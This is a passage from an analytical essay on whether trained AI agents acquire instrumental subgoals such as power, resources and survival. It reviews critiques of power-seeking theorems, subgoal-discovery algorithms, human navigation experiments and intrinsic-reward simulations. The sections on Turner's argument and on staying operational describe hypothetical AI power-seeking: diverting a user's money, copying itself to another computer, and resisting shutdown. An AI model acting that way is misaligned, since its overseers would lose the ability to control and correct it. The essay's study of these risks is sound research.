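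Thorstad also objects to relying on the number of states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a closed network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is best in most shufflings. In the Pac-Man example, replacing the ghost with five separate ways of counting sheep would put five of the seven endings on the left, so left would be best in five-sevenths of the shufflings. If adding harmless states would change what agents do, designers have an easy fix for shutdown avoidance; otherwise, the number of states is a poor guide to behavior.

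He thinks a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike and value them similarly. That seems right, and it suggests we should look at how agents get their values. If a man helps an old lady across the street, his upbringing made him unlikely to have the shuffled preferences that would have led him to rob her, so he did not avoid them by luck. As Thorstad notes, the theorem contains no model of training. The theorem still holds, but this omission limits what we can predict from it about any particular trained agent.

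Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He finds that rationality then favors choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, and allow more choices later. He finds no better than even odds that such an agent will promote its own survival or acquire resources. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources first. (Even the preservation of desires is in dispute: *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.)

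Critics have objected that Gallow assigns desires at random, as if how much an agent likes one world had no bearing on how much it likes a similar one. Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could find and asked what should replace it. A separate problem is that even if no plan is more likely than another to be best, the best plan can be very likely to include a step that many plans share. Suppose a robot has five possible plans, each equally likely to suit its goal best, and four of them begin with charging its battery. There is then an 80% chance that the best plan begins with charging. A value for being charged would be worth storing even if no single plan came up often.

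Gallow also says he knows of a natural probability distribution over desires but not over the decisions an agent might face. For a trained agent, though, the training tasks provide a distribution over decisions, and engineers could in principle count how often each means is useful in those tasks.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a modest version of the thesis. He imagines an agent with random preferences, where no outcome has an advantage in advance, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. More power, for him, means being able to bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A type of power is *weakly* convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose more of it as less, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent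 if it does so with probability 1. He considers four ways in which one situation might give more power than another:

| The more powerful situation offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| every lottery the other offers, and more | strict |
| the other's lotteries, with extra room in every direction | absolute |
| a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | weak |
| a relabelled copy, with extra room in every direction | strict |

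Most real choices close some possibilities and open others, so these definitions often can't rank them. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking would work for every random agent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome always gets its way under A, and 5/6 of the time under B. An agent that wants only one outcome gets it 1/3 of the time under A and 1/2 under B. Which kind of power is worth more depends on what the agent wants, and in training that depends on the tasks. Tasks with many acceptable answers and one disastrous one would reward ruling out an outcome, while tasks with a single right answer would reward making one outcome more likely.

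Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a real chance of gaining near-absolute power, since such power would help achieve nearly any goal. No ordinary training exercise offers power like that, so recurrence gives no reason to expect an agent to have stored a value for gaining it.

### The argument from training

Alexander Turner, the lead author of both theorems, also argues from training. He expects people to configure AI systems to complete tasks reliably and without supervision, which will reinforce whatever behavior completes them. Many tasks involve gaining some form of power, such as money, access or computing time, so a system that completes them by gaining power is repeatedly reinforced for doing so. Turner concludes that the parts of the network responsible will probably come to prioritize power for the AI's own sake, as well as for the user's benefit.

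The weakest premise of this argument about recurrence may be that *many* tasks involve seeking power, which someone could check by looking through a training set. The final step also needs support. An agent that gets computing time because the task requires it may act the same throughout training as one that values having it, so rewarding the action could strengthen either motive.

In the weak form Turner describes, an AI reserves slightly too much computing power "just in case", bargains too hard, or moves a little of the user's money into its own account. The first two could pass for innocent mistakes. In the strong form, the AI copies itself to another computer in case something happens to the original, and explains that this will help it serve the user. Neither form requires a long-term plan, and the AI might care about the people it works for.

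He predicts that AI agents will be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals, and that they will seek power in unfamiliar situations without doing so as part of a larger plan. He admits that these predictions are vague, and tests on language models provide only indirect evidence about them.

One critic replied that both predictions already looked true and that neither needed a special explanation. An agent that handles many kinds of tasks should keep some savings and buy a little spare computing power, much as people buy insurance without knowing what will go wrong. Every agent also has to stop deliberating at some point and act. A person's muscles contract when nerves signal them to, but that doesn't show that the person values muscle contractions for their own sake.

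Turner replied that the critic had reversed the levels. He meant that small parts of the network together make up an *agent* that wants power, without any broader plan that calls for it. He was not claiming that the parts want power while the agent as a whole uses them for something else.

The critic is right that buying spare computing power is often sensible, and neither prediction clearly distinguishes the two accounts. An agent following a useful rule of thumb would also seek resources in unfamiliar situations, without having a larger plan. To distinguish the accounts, one would have to test whether the agent kept buying spare computing power that it knew was useless.

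Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay about which motives training might favor, adds two considerations. Patterns of thought that apply widely get reinforced in more circumstances, which favors valuing resources in general over having many narrow values. Reasoning that an agent never uses in training may also atrophy. The essay applies this to AIs that behave well only as part of a long-term scheme, but it could also apply to ordinary subgoals. Suppose an agent learns to get computing time because it helps, and to leave it alone when it doesn't. If computing time helps in every training exercise, the agent never uses the second half of that rule and might lose it.

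### Information, resources and staying operational

Of the convergent subgoals, gathering information is the one we can most safely expect to recur in training. Tarsney notes that an agent that learns something without using any resources can still do whatever it would have done otherwise. Most training tasks also leave the agent missing information it needs. The coding agent opens files to find out what is in them, and it can also run tests, search documentation or ask the user, so gathering information recurs more often than any one way of doing it. But gathering information in training does use resources. An agent that read every file before making a small fix might run out of time, so training should favor finding out enough and then starting work.

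Whether acquiring resources recurs as a subgoal in training depends on how engineers build the tasks. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power could extend an agent's options in every direction, though he considers this connection more tenuous. In a coding exercise with a fixed budget, the agent has no way to get more resources. In a simulated business, money might matter in almost every decision. How much money the agent learns to seek depends on whether a surplus raises its score. A surplus adds nothing if engineers reset the accounts after every exercise and score only the finished work, but if the score is the closing balance, more money always raises it.

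Staying operational has perhaps the strongest case for being a convergent subgoal. Tarsney points out that a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and that a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. But how often this subgoal recurs in training varies enormously. In many video games, avoiding death matters almost all the time, so an agent trained on them has good reason to store the value of staying alive. In coding exercises, nobody threatens to switch the agent off, though it may have to keep a server from crashing or finish before a time limit. An agent that learned to value keeping its programs running might extend this to keeping itself running if it treated a stop order as another kind of crash, but we can't tell whether it would from the fact that the subgoal is convergent.

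Even if shutdown avoidance rarely came up in training, an agent might still resist being switched off. A capable planner that had never faced shutdown could work out, the first time someone tried to switch it off, that it couldn't finish its task once it was off. It would be pursuing survival only because its planning at that moment showed that the task required it, so it should stop resisting once it learned that someone else had finished the task.

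## Algorithms that find recurring subgoals, and whether people choose the same ones

In a small simulated building, a program can count in seconds how often each means helps, though the same count across ten thousand coding exercises would take a lot of work. The program finds the best route for every trip an agent might make and counts how often each place appears. Since about 2001, reinforcement-learning researchers have used searches like this to choose subgoals for options, the stored routines described earlier. Psychologists have since tested whether people who learn their way around similar places pick the same subgoals.

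### Comparing successes with failures

Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto published an early method for finding subgoals in 2001. Their program goes through the agent's past runs and picks out states that are common in successful runs but not in unsuccessful ones, according to *Skill characterization based on betweenness* (Şimşek and Barto, 2008).

Suppose a robot starts in the left-hand of two rooms and has to find a parcel in the right-hand one. It makes ten attempts and finds the parcel in six. For each state, the program counts how many successful and failed attempts visited it. The robot went through the door in all six successes and none of the four failures. It visited a corner of the first room in half of the successes (three) and half of the failures (two), so visiting the corner made no difference. The starting point appears in every attempt, so it makes no difference either. The parcel's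 location scores as well as the door, but the program has to exclude it because it is the goal. The program therefore chooses the door and gives the robot an option for getting there.

Şimşek and Barto point out that this method works only after the agent has succeeded at least once, and that it usually needs many more successes. It also compares only routes to the same destination, so if the robot only ever fetches parcels from the right-hand room, the program will never find a staircase that would help with other errands. Martin Stolle and Doina Precup dealt with this by collecting runs from many tasks with different starts and destinations. But their agent had to know the best way to do all those tasks before it could find the subgoals that would have helped it learn them.

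### Counting shortest paths

Şimşek and Barto instead measure how useful a state is for getting around in general. They draw the agent's world as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow for each possible move, and give each state $v$ the score

$$B(v) = \sum_{s \neq t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\, w_{st}$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the start and end of a trip, $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between them, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. The weight $w_{st}$ reflects how much the trip matters. When all trips have equal weight, the score is the state's betweenness, a standard measure of how central a point is in a graph.

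Suppose an agent moves through two rooms with four states each, joined by a door. It can move directly between any two states in the same room, and between any of the eight room states and the door. Of the 28 pairs of room states, 12 are in the same room, so the shortest path between them is a single move. The other 16 pairs are in different rooms, and their only shortest path goes through the door. No room state lies on a shortest path between two others. Şimşek and Barto choose the states that score higher on this measure than their immediate neighbours, so the door is the only subgoal here.

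The weights connect this measure to recurrence. If $w_{st}$ is the probability that the agent must travel from $s$ to $t$, and each trip has only one shortest path, then $B(v)$ is the share of trips that pass through $v$. If all 28 trips are equally likely, the door scores 16/28, or about 0.57. If the agent stays in one room on 95% of its trips, the door in the same building scores only 0.05. The unweighted score is closer to a measure of convergence, because it treats every possible destination as equally important.

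In tic-tac-toe, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths that ended in a win and 0 to all others. The highest-scoring board gave the agent two ways to set up a fork, which threatens two winning lines at once. In a simulated taxi job, the high-scoring states included reaching the waiting passenger, arriving at the destination with the passenger on board, and passing through gaps in the street grid. These were close to the subgoals that programmers had chosen by hand for the same problem.

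They also tested whether such subgoals help an agent learn. One agent had only basic moves, a second also had options for reaching the high-betweenness states, and a third instead had the same number of options for reaching random states. In three simulated worlds, each agent worked through 100 tasks with randomly chosen goals. The options based on betweenness greatly reduced the number of steps. The random options sometimes helped, but much less, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right subgoals.

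A program needs a complete map to calculate betweenness exactly. Şimşek and Barto therefore also tried a less demanding method, where the agent makes small maps from short stretches of experience and keeps the states that score highest in their neighbourhood often enough.

Doors are a convenient case because a door is a single state, whereas being charged is a feature that many states share. Suppose a robot moves among 100 locations with its battery either low or full, which makes 200 states. With only one charging dock, every path from a low battery to a full one passes through the dock, so it gets a high score. If there are sockets everywhere, the paths spread out and no single state scores high, although a full battery is just as useful. Şimşek and Barto had a similar difficulty in tic-tac-toe, where an agent can rarely reach one particular board. They solved it with a single option that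 aimed for any of ten boards with a possible fork.

Staying operational is even harder to find this way. An agent that has been switched off can't reach any other state, so no path passes through the "off" state, and the agent is on in every state along every path. A program that counts paths would therefore never pick out staying on as a subgoal, however much depended on it. Bottleneck methods best support the argument about convergent subgoals when an agent has to acquire something and there are only a few ways to get it.

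### The shortest description of many solutions

A bad choice of subgoals can be worse than having none. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) simulated an agent learning by trial and error to cross a building with four rooms. With options for reaching the doorways, the agent found the shortest route much sooner than it did with only single moves. With options for reaching the corners, it learned much more slowly than with single moves alone. The slowdown resembles the utility problem in planning programs, where useless stored rules can slow a solver down.

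Botvinick and Weinstein (2014) showed in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* that the same doorways help an agent that plans in its head, using a similar building. Their best planner could jump ahead, predicting where an option would end without imagining each step. They also gave the planners a 10% chance of losing their place at every step. A planner that has to imagine 20 steps would then finish about 12% of the time, whereas one that needs only four jumps would finish about 66% of the time. In their simulations, planning sometimes worked only if the planner could jump.

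Solway and colleagues wanted to define the *best* set of subroutines for a given set of tasks. Their answer is the set that makes the optimal solutions to all the tasks shortest to describe, given that the agent can reuse its subroutines. If an agent has $n$ alternatives at some point, it takes $\log_2 n$ bits to specify which one it chooses. The length of the whole description is

$$L = \sum_i \log_2 n_i$$

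where $n_i$ is the number of alternatives at the $i$-th choice that the description has to specify. The description specifies a subroutine's steps once, however many tasks use them.

As a simplified example, suppose an agent has twenty tasks of five steps each, and each step is a choice among four moves. Each choice takes 2 bits to describe, so each task takes 10 bits and all twenty take 200. If every task follows the same five steps to a doorway, the agent can store those steps as a subroutine, which takes 10 bits to describe. Each task then needs only one choice among five alternatives (the four moves and the subroutine), which takes about 2.32 bits. The total, including the subroutine, is about 56 bits.

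A task that can't use the subroutine takes 11.6 bits instead of 10, because the agent still has the subroutine as an alternative at every step. The subroutine therefore has to serve at least five of the twenty tasks to reduce the total number of bits. Recurrence matters here for the same reason as in the formula for the amortization payoff.

Solway and colleagues prove that the set of subroutines with the shortest description also minimizes the geometric mean of the number of attempts an agent needs to discover its solutions by trial and error. In the four-room building, the best division separated the rooms at the doorways.

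They then ran four experiments to see whether people divide up tasks in the same way.

In the first, 40 people learned a town of ten locations by practising naming each location's three neighbours. They practised for at least 40 minutes and never saw a map. Before making deliveries, they chose where to put a bus stop that they could travel to from anywhere. A single link joined the two halves of the town. After adjusting for chance, people chose the two locations at that link 4.4 times as often as the others. Familiarity can't explain this, because every location had the same number of neighbours and came up equally often in practice.

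The bus stop may have prompted people to think about central locations, so the second experiment left it out. Ten people learned a town of 19 locations, this time with a map. When asked to mark the locations, in any order, along a shortest route, they tended to mark the bottleneck first. This suggests they planned how to get between the two halves before filling in the rest.

In the third experiment, 21 people judged whether a location lay on the shortest route between two others. They answered faster when that location was the bottleneck, regardless of whether the correct answer was yes or no. The fourth experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of pieces between three posts under rules about which piece may sit on which. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one crossing a single boundary between regions of the puzzle and the other crossing two.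 Of 35 people, 17 mostly chose the solution with one boundary and seven mostly chose the other.

The samples were small and mostly young adults from Princeton, but the results were consistent across four different tasks. They don't show that people minimize description length in particular, because when a town has an obvious bottleneck, nearly every theory of subgoals predicts that people will choose it.

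### Counting the time spent searching

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) includes planning time in its definition of a good subgoal. In its example, someone leaving work to post a letter may find it easier to head for a familiar café and work out the rest of the route from there.

For a planner that uses some search algorithm, the value of aiming for subgoal $z$ from state $s$ is

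$$R_{\text{Alg}}(s,z) = \sum_{\pi,\,t} P_{\text{Alg}}(\pi,t \mid s,z)\,\big[R(\pi) - t\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the plan the algorithm finds, $t$ is the time it takes to find it, and $P_{\text{Alg}}$ is the probability of each plan and search time. $R(\pi)$ is minus the number of states in the plan, so shorter plans are better. The planner then strings subgoals together in the best way it can:

$$V_Z^g(s) = \max_{z \in Z \cup \{g\}} \big\{ R_{\text{Alg}}(s,z) + V_Z^g(z) \big\}$$

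$Z$ is the set of available subgoals and $g$ is the final goal, whose own value is zero. Finally, the value of the whole set is its average over the tasks the agent faces, where $p(s_0,g)$ is the probability of having to get from $s_0$ to $g$:

$$V(Z) = \sum_{s_0,\,g} p(s_0,g)\, V_Z^g(s_0)$$

Suppose the direct route to the post office has a length of 10 and takes 60 units of time to plan, so its value is −70. The route to the café has a length of 5 and takes 5 units to plan, and the route from there to the post office has a length of 7 and takes 15 units to plan. Going via the café therefore has a value of −10 − 22 = −32. The walk is 2 units longer, but planning it takes 40 fewer units of time. If the café helps this much on one trip in ten and the planner ignores it on the others, having the café as a subgoal raises $V(Z)$ by 3.8.

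In these equations, the planner needs to store only the subgoal, not the route to the café, as with the journalist and her interviews. However, the equations leave out the effort of learning subgoals and choosing among them. Adding a subgoal to $Z$ can therefore never lower $V(Z)$, and a set containing every state would do at least as well as any other. Correa and colleagues avoid this problem in their comparisons by scoring each state as if it were the only subgoal available.

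The best subgoal also depends on how the planner searches. Correa and colleagues considered four algorithms, including breadth-first search, which examines all the states one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on. Iterative deepening gets a similar result with less memory by searching one path at a time up to a depth limit, then repeating with a higher limit. Both searched less in a simple grid when they had a subgoal at the midpoint of the route. In the earlier example, with four moves available at each step, splitting the six-step search into two three-step searches cuts the work from about 4,096 states to about 128.

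A planner that wandered at random took longer when it had to reach the midpoint first. It could usually reach the goal without passing through the midpoint, so finding the midpoint was extra work. How much planning a stored subgoal saves therefore depends partly on the planner, and two agents with the same tasks may have reason to store different subgoals.

Correa and colleagues compared the subgoals that different theories select in all 11,117 connected graphs with eight states. The states that most helped iterative deepening were largely those with high betweenness, while the best states for the random walker were largely those with the most neighbours. Breadth-first search and the theory of Solway and colleagues each gave yet another pattern.

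They then tested people on 30 of these graphs, which varied much more than the graphs in earlier experiments. Of the 952 people who finished the experiment, 806 navigated efficiently enough to be included. Participants moved between icons arranged in a circle, and the arrangement gave no clue to how the icons were connected. During a trip they saw only the connections from their current icon, but between trips they could look at all the connections. Afterwards they named a location they would visit on the way from one icon to another, and a location they would set as a subgoal.

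People might have just named the places they had visited most. To separate visit frequency from betweenness, Correa and colleagues added short trips between neighbouring icons, chosen to bring people to the less popular locations more often. The table shows how much better than random choice each explanation predicted people's stated subgoals, measured by a likelihood-ratio statistic.

| Basis for choosing a subgoal | Improvement over random choice |
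|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 |
| Plan length and search time, iterative deepening | 5,183 |
| Plan length and search time, breadth-first search | 4,413 |
| Shortest description, from Solway and colleagues | 3,930 |
| How often the person had visited the location | 3,223 |
| Number of neighbours | 2,534 |
| Plan length and search time, random walk | 687 |

Betweenness fits people's choices best, although it doesn't include search time. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like betweenness as an easily computed approximation to the subgoals that would save them the most planning. That is plausible, but exact betweenness also requires finding the shortest paths for every trip, which the participants probably didn't do. It is still unclear how people choose their subgoals.

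The subgoals people named were also only modestly related to the routes they took. When several routes were equally short, the one a person took passed through the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% if they had chosen at random. Because the instructions told people that setting subgoals might help, the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people pick than about how often they use subgoals without a prompt.

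Finding good subgoals also takes computation, and Correa and colleagues note that a brute-force search for the best set takes more than solving the task does. Yuu Jinnai and colleagues proved in 2019 that finding the smallest set of options that brings planning time below a given limit is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it quickly on every large problem. They also found a faster method whose answer is within a known bound of the best one. An agent that has to do this search itself would usually do better with such an approximation, or with subgoals it picks up during ordinary learning.

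### When the tasks change, the subgoals change

In the experiments so far, tasks were mostly spread evenly over the graph, so a location's usefulness depended on the layout. In *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020) kept the layout neutral and varied the tasks.

In one experiment, 87 people learned a subway with ten stations in a loop. During training they often had to travel from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6, and from 10 to 7, and the rest of their trips were random. Then they had to travel from station 6 to station 1, which is five stops in either direction. They should have had no preference if they had stored no structure, or one based only on the layout, but 58 of the 87 set off towards station 5.

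Tomov and colleagues explain this preference by supposing that people group stations that appear in the same trips. Given the frequent trips, the likely groups are stations 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 10. Going through station 5 crosses one boundary between groups, while going through station 7 crosses two. Weighting betweenness by how often each trip occurs would not predict the preference, because the frequent trips pass through stations 2 and 5 on one side of the loop and 8 and 9 on the other, so the two directions tie. People seem to have stored something about regions as well as individual stations.

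In a second experiment, the researchers removed station 10, so the route through station 7 became shorter. Of 78 people whose training favoured the unhelpful groups, 53 still set off the longer way. People whose training was random or favoured the helpful groups did this less often, but the helpful groups gave no clear advantage over random training.

In a third experiment, with 127 people, the preference built up gradually during one set of trips and reversed when the researchers switched to another set.

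These results are probably the best evidence in this area that people store what recurs in their *own* tasks, even when nothing about the environment makes it useful in general. This can also lead to mistakes, as when people used groups formed from past trips on a new trip and got the wrong answer. But more experience could change the groups.

### Neural networks that learn shortest routes

People might find good subgoals by reasoning, but a neural network can acquire a similar preference without calculating betweenness. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, to produce shortest paths between two states. They used the 30 graphs from Correa and colleagues' experiment and 50 larger graphs with 15 states each.

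The networks were trained on three quarters of the possible trips and tested on the rest. One version generated the path from start to finish and got about 80% of the longer new paths completely right. Another filled in the missing states in any order and got about 98% completely right, although it had the advantage of being given the number of missing states.

Many trips had several equally short paths. Training included each of these equally often, so the data for any single trip did not favour one path over another. The trained networks still tended to choose the path whose states had higher average betweenness. The effect was small, but it appeared in every training run and persisted when Li and McClelland added short paths to even out how often each state appeared.

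The likely reason is that the networks learned all the trips together. A state that helps with many trips is a good guess in general, so the network also favors it on trips where another path would be just as good. Li and McClelland describe this preference as "cached" in the network's weights, because the network learns it during training and doesn't have to work out which states are central each time.

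The preference was strongest early in training, when the networks sometimes inserted popular states into paths where they didn't belong. With more practice, the networks learned the exceptions and the preference weakened, but it remained above chance. A stored preference for a generally useful state can therefore cause mistakes early in learning, but further training on the cases where it misleads can correct many of them.

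The networks' training task mattered more than their design. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes one item at a time, developed a similar preference. Networks trained on random walks through the same graphs did not, although they could predict valid paths, and networks trained on routes that visit every state exactly once did not either. Learning how the states connect was not enough to produce the preference, which seems to have depended on training with efficient routes to many different destinations.

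This is relevant to the fifth step of the original argument, that agents store the values they would benefit from storing. Training did not reward the networks for saving computation. But they had only one or two layers to produce each prediction, so a general estimate of which states are useful may have been a good use of a small network.

For the network that could fill in states in any order, Li and McClelland treated the first state it chose as its subgoal. However, these choices did not match the subgoals that people pick. The network was more certain that central states would appear somewhere on the path, but it often filled in less central ones first because it was surer of their exact position. It had learned which states are useful, but it did not plan towards them as people seem to.

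### Using a subgoal and wanting it

In all these studies, the chosen state helps the agent reach some other goal. People put the bus stop at the bottleneck because they expected to make deliveries, and a network that favours a path through a central state still completes the required path. The studies support the claim that agents select recurring subgoals. They do not show terminalization, which requires an agent to keep pursuing such a state after it has stopped being useful.

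Options come a little closer to this. Botvinick and Weinstein explain that each option can have its own "pseudo-reward" for certain outcomes, which defines the agent's goal while the option runs. An agent using a doorway option therefore pursues the doorway for a few steps. But when the option ends, the agent goes back to choosing by the rewards of the main task. If the door no longer led anywhere useful, the agent could learn to stop choosing the option, even though the option still aimed at the door.

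The second subway experiment by Tomov and colleagues comes closest to testing terminalization, because people set off towards station 5 when the other way was shorter. But they were trying to reach station 1, and the researchers ended the test after one move. The participants appear to have misjudged the route, and nothing in their behaviour suggests that they wanted to be at station 5.

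## Simulations in which a limited agent does better when rewarded for means

The researchers in the subway experiments paid people nothing for reaching station 5. If they had paid a little for each visit, the station would have become an end as well as a means, and some people would probably have gone there too often. Even so, simulations since 2009 suggest that a designer who cares only about the final destination can often do better by rewarding intermediate steps too, when the agent has limited time, foresight or perception.

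### The optimal reward problem

In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treated the choice of reward as an optimization problem. The designer has a measure $F$, called fitness, that scores an agent's whole history $h$, for example by counting its meals. The agent $A$ learns from a reward function $r$, which may differ from $F$. The designer looks for the reward function that leads to the highest expected fitness:

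$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

$P$ is a distribution over environments $E$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the designer can choose from. $\langle A(r), E\rangle$ means agent $A$ acting in environment $E$ with reward $r$. The set $\mathcal{R}$ always includes the reward equal to the agent's fitness gains as they occur, so the best reward can't do worse than that one.

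An agent without limits can't do better when rewarded for means than when rewarded for fitness, because it always finds the behaviour with the highest expected reward. If its reward is fitness, it already gets the highest possible expected fitness. A limited agent may never find that behaviour, and a different reward may bring it closer. A short life is also a limit. Many of the simulated agents use Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each state and eventually learns the best actions, but their lives usually end before then.

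Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels about human preferences. Someone who fully understood how the world works would have the most descendants by caring only about how many they had, but someone without that understanding does better by also caring about eating and sex.

### Water and boxes

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto simulated an agent that lives for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions change from one life to the next. The agent gains one point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry, and it gets hungry again one step after eating. Drinking adds no fitness and is purely a means to eating, because a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

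The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the agent's reward is 0.04 lower per step when it is thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one penalized thirst in this way. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

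An agent whose reward depended only on food could also learn that drinking is valuable, because drinking lets it eat. Rewarding the agent for not being thirsty spared it some of that learning. It still had to find the water in each new life, and it stored what it learned as ordinary cached values. The need for water could be built into the reward because it is the same in every life, while the route to water changes and has to be learned. However, water was essential in every environment, so the experiment can't show how often a means must recur before it is worth rewarding.

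In a second world, the agent gets food from two boxes. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it on the step right after opening the box. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 on a step when a box was just opening and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. When the food arrived, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, whereas an agent rewarded only for food still had to learn this.

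The reward for opening boxes didn't depend on the food, so the agent would presumably have kept opening them even if the food had never come. That resembles terminalization, except that the search gave the agent this reward at the start of its life.

With the best reward, the agent also learned to run back and forth between the two boxes. An open box stayed open for ten steps on average, and the agent could usually reach the other box in fewer. Agents with the food-based reward mostly waited beside one box. Under some other reward functions, the agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

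### Changing the agent's limits

If rewards for means make up for an agent's limits, they should stop helping when the limits go away. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* with an agent that hunts worms in three dead-end corridors. Each time it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. From some positions it has to look eight steps ahead to foresee eating the worm, and with a shorter horizon it has no reason to prefer one direction over another.

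The researchers added a bonus of $1 - 1/c$ to the reward, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. An action it last took two steps ago earns 0.5, and one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9. They then searched for the best weights on this bonus and on eating. An agent that didn't plan at all gained nothing from the bonus, because it ignored rewards and moved at random. An agent that looked at least eight steps ahead also gained nothing, because it already acted optimally. The bonus helped agents with planning depths between these two a lot, sometimes as much as looking at least two more steps ahead.

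In three other tests, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead but had a faulty model of the world. In one, it couldn't see a worm until reaching it. In another, it couldn't tell two squares in a dark room apart. In the third, a fan blew it away from the worm, and its model couldn't represent how the wind depended on the worm's position. The table converts the scores to worms per 10,000 steps.

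| Limit | Reward for eating only | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see distant worms | 0.09 | 745 | 1,153 |
| Can't tell dark squares apart | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| Can't model the wind | 335 | 806 | 826 |

The comparison agent in the first row keeps track of which corridors it has checked. The comparison agents in the other two rows avoid places that are hard to model.

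The first row is so extreme because the agent's model kept predicting worms where the agent had eaten before, so the agent got stuck. Singh and colleagues report the same experiment with lives of 10,000 steps. When rewarded only for eating, the agent ate an average of 1.09 worms per life, and with the best reward it ate 408.7. An agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward gave 0.147 for eating and up to 0.989 for an action the agent hadn't taken recently, so the agent that ate the most got most of its reward for taking such actions.

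In the worlds with the dark room and the fan, the best rewards strongly penalized places where the agent's predictions were often wrong, so the agent learned to go around them. The two worlds have different obstacles, but avoiding unpredictable places was useful in both. The reward that worked best in the dark room also worked well with the fan, where it led to 782 worms per 10,000 steps.

Sorg and colleagues built these worlds to expose particular limits. They also tried a standard test problem, in which the agent must swing up a two-jointed arm by applying force at one joint. Rewarding the agent for the height of the arm's tip helped at every level of detail they tried except the coarsest.

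### Rewards that a network learns over many lives

Trying thousands of reward functions one by one is feasible only in very simple worlds. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to produce the rewards. Only the network carries over from one life to the next. Each life starts with a new agent that behaves randomly at first and learns only from the network's rewards. During that life, the training program estimates how a small change to the network would alter what the agent learns, and therefore how much task reward the agent would collect over the rest of its life. The program adjusts the network to increase that total.

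In one world, the agent has to pick up a key before it can open any of three boxes. The key is a bottleneck with no value of its own. Agents that learned from the task reward never learned to open a box. When the network learned to reward agents for getting the key, they explored the boxes almost as well as possible, even though the objects moved in every episode and the world had more than three billion states.

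The network could also stop rewarding a means that was no longer useful. In another world, each life had a hidden goal in a fixed place. The network rewarded the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, and then for returning to the goal. A standard exploration bonus, based on how often the agent had visited each place, kept drawing the agent elsewhere after it found the goal. In a third world, the best and worst objects swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network began to penalize the agent's current favourite, so the agent became less committed to it and adapted quickly to the swap.

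The network could do this because it received the agent's whole history as input, and versions that received only the current step did worse. An agent rewarded for a means therefore doesn't have to pursue it blindly. The reward can depend on the conditions that make the means useful, as long as it is computed from the relevant information and those conditions vary during training.

Zheng and colleagues also gave the learned rewards to different kinds of agents. The rewards still helped when they swapped left with right and up with down, added diagonal moves, or used agents with a different learning algorithm. A method that transferred ready-made behavior did better than the learned rewards in the original setting, but it did badly when the directions changed. The journalist's stored goal of getting interviews likewise stays useful when the way to get them changes.

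### Bonuses that cancel

These rewards change what the agent is trying to achieve. A designer can also add bonuses that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this method, called potential-based shaping, in 1999. As Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, explain, the bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

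$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

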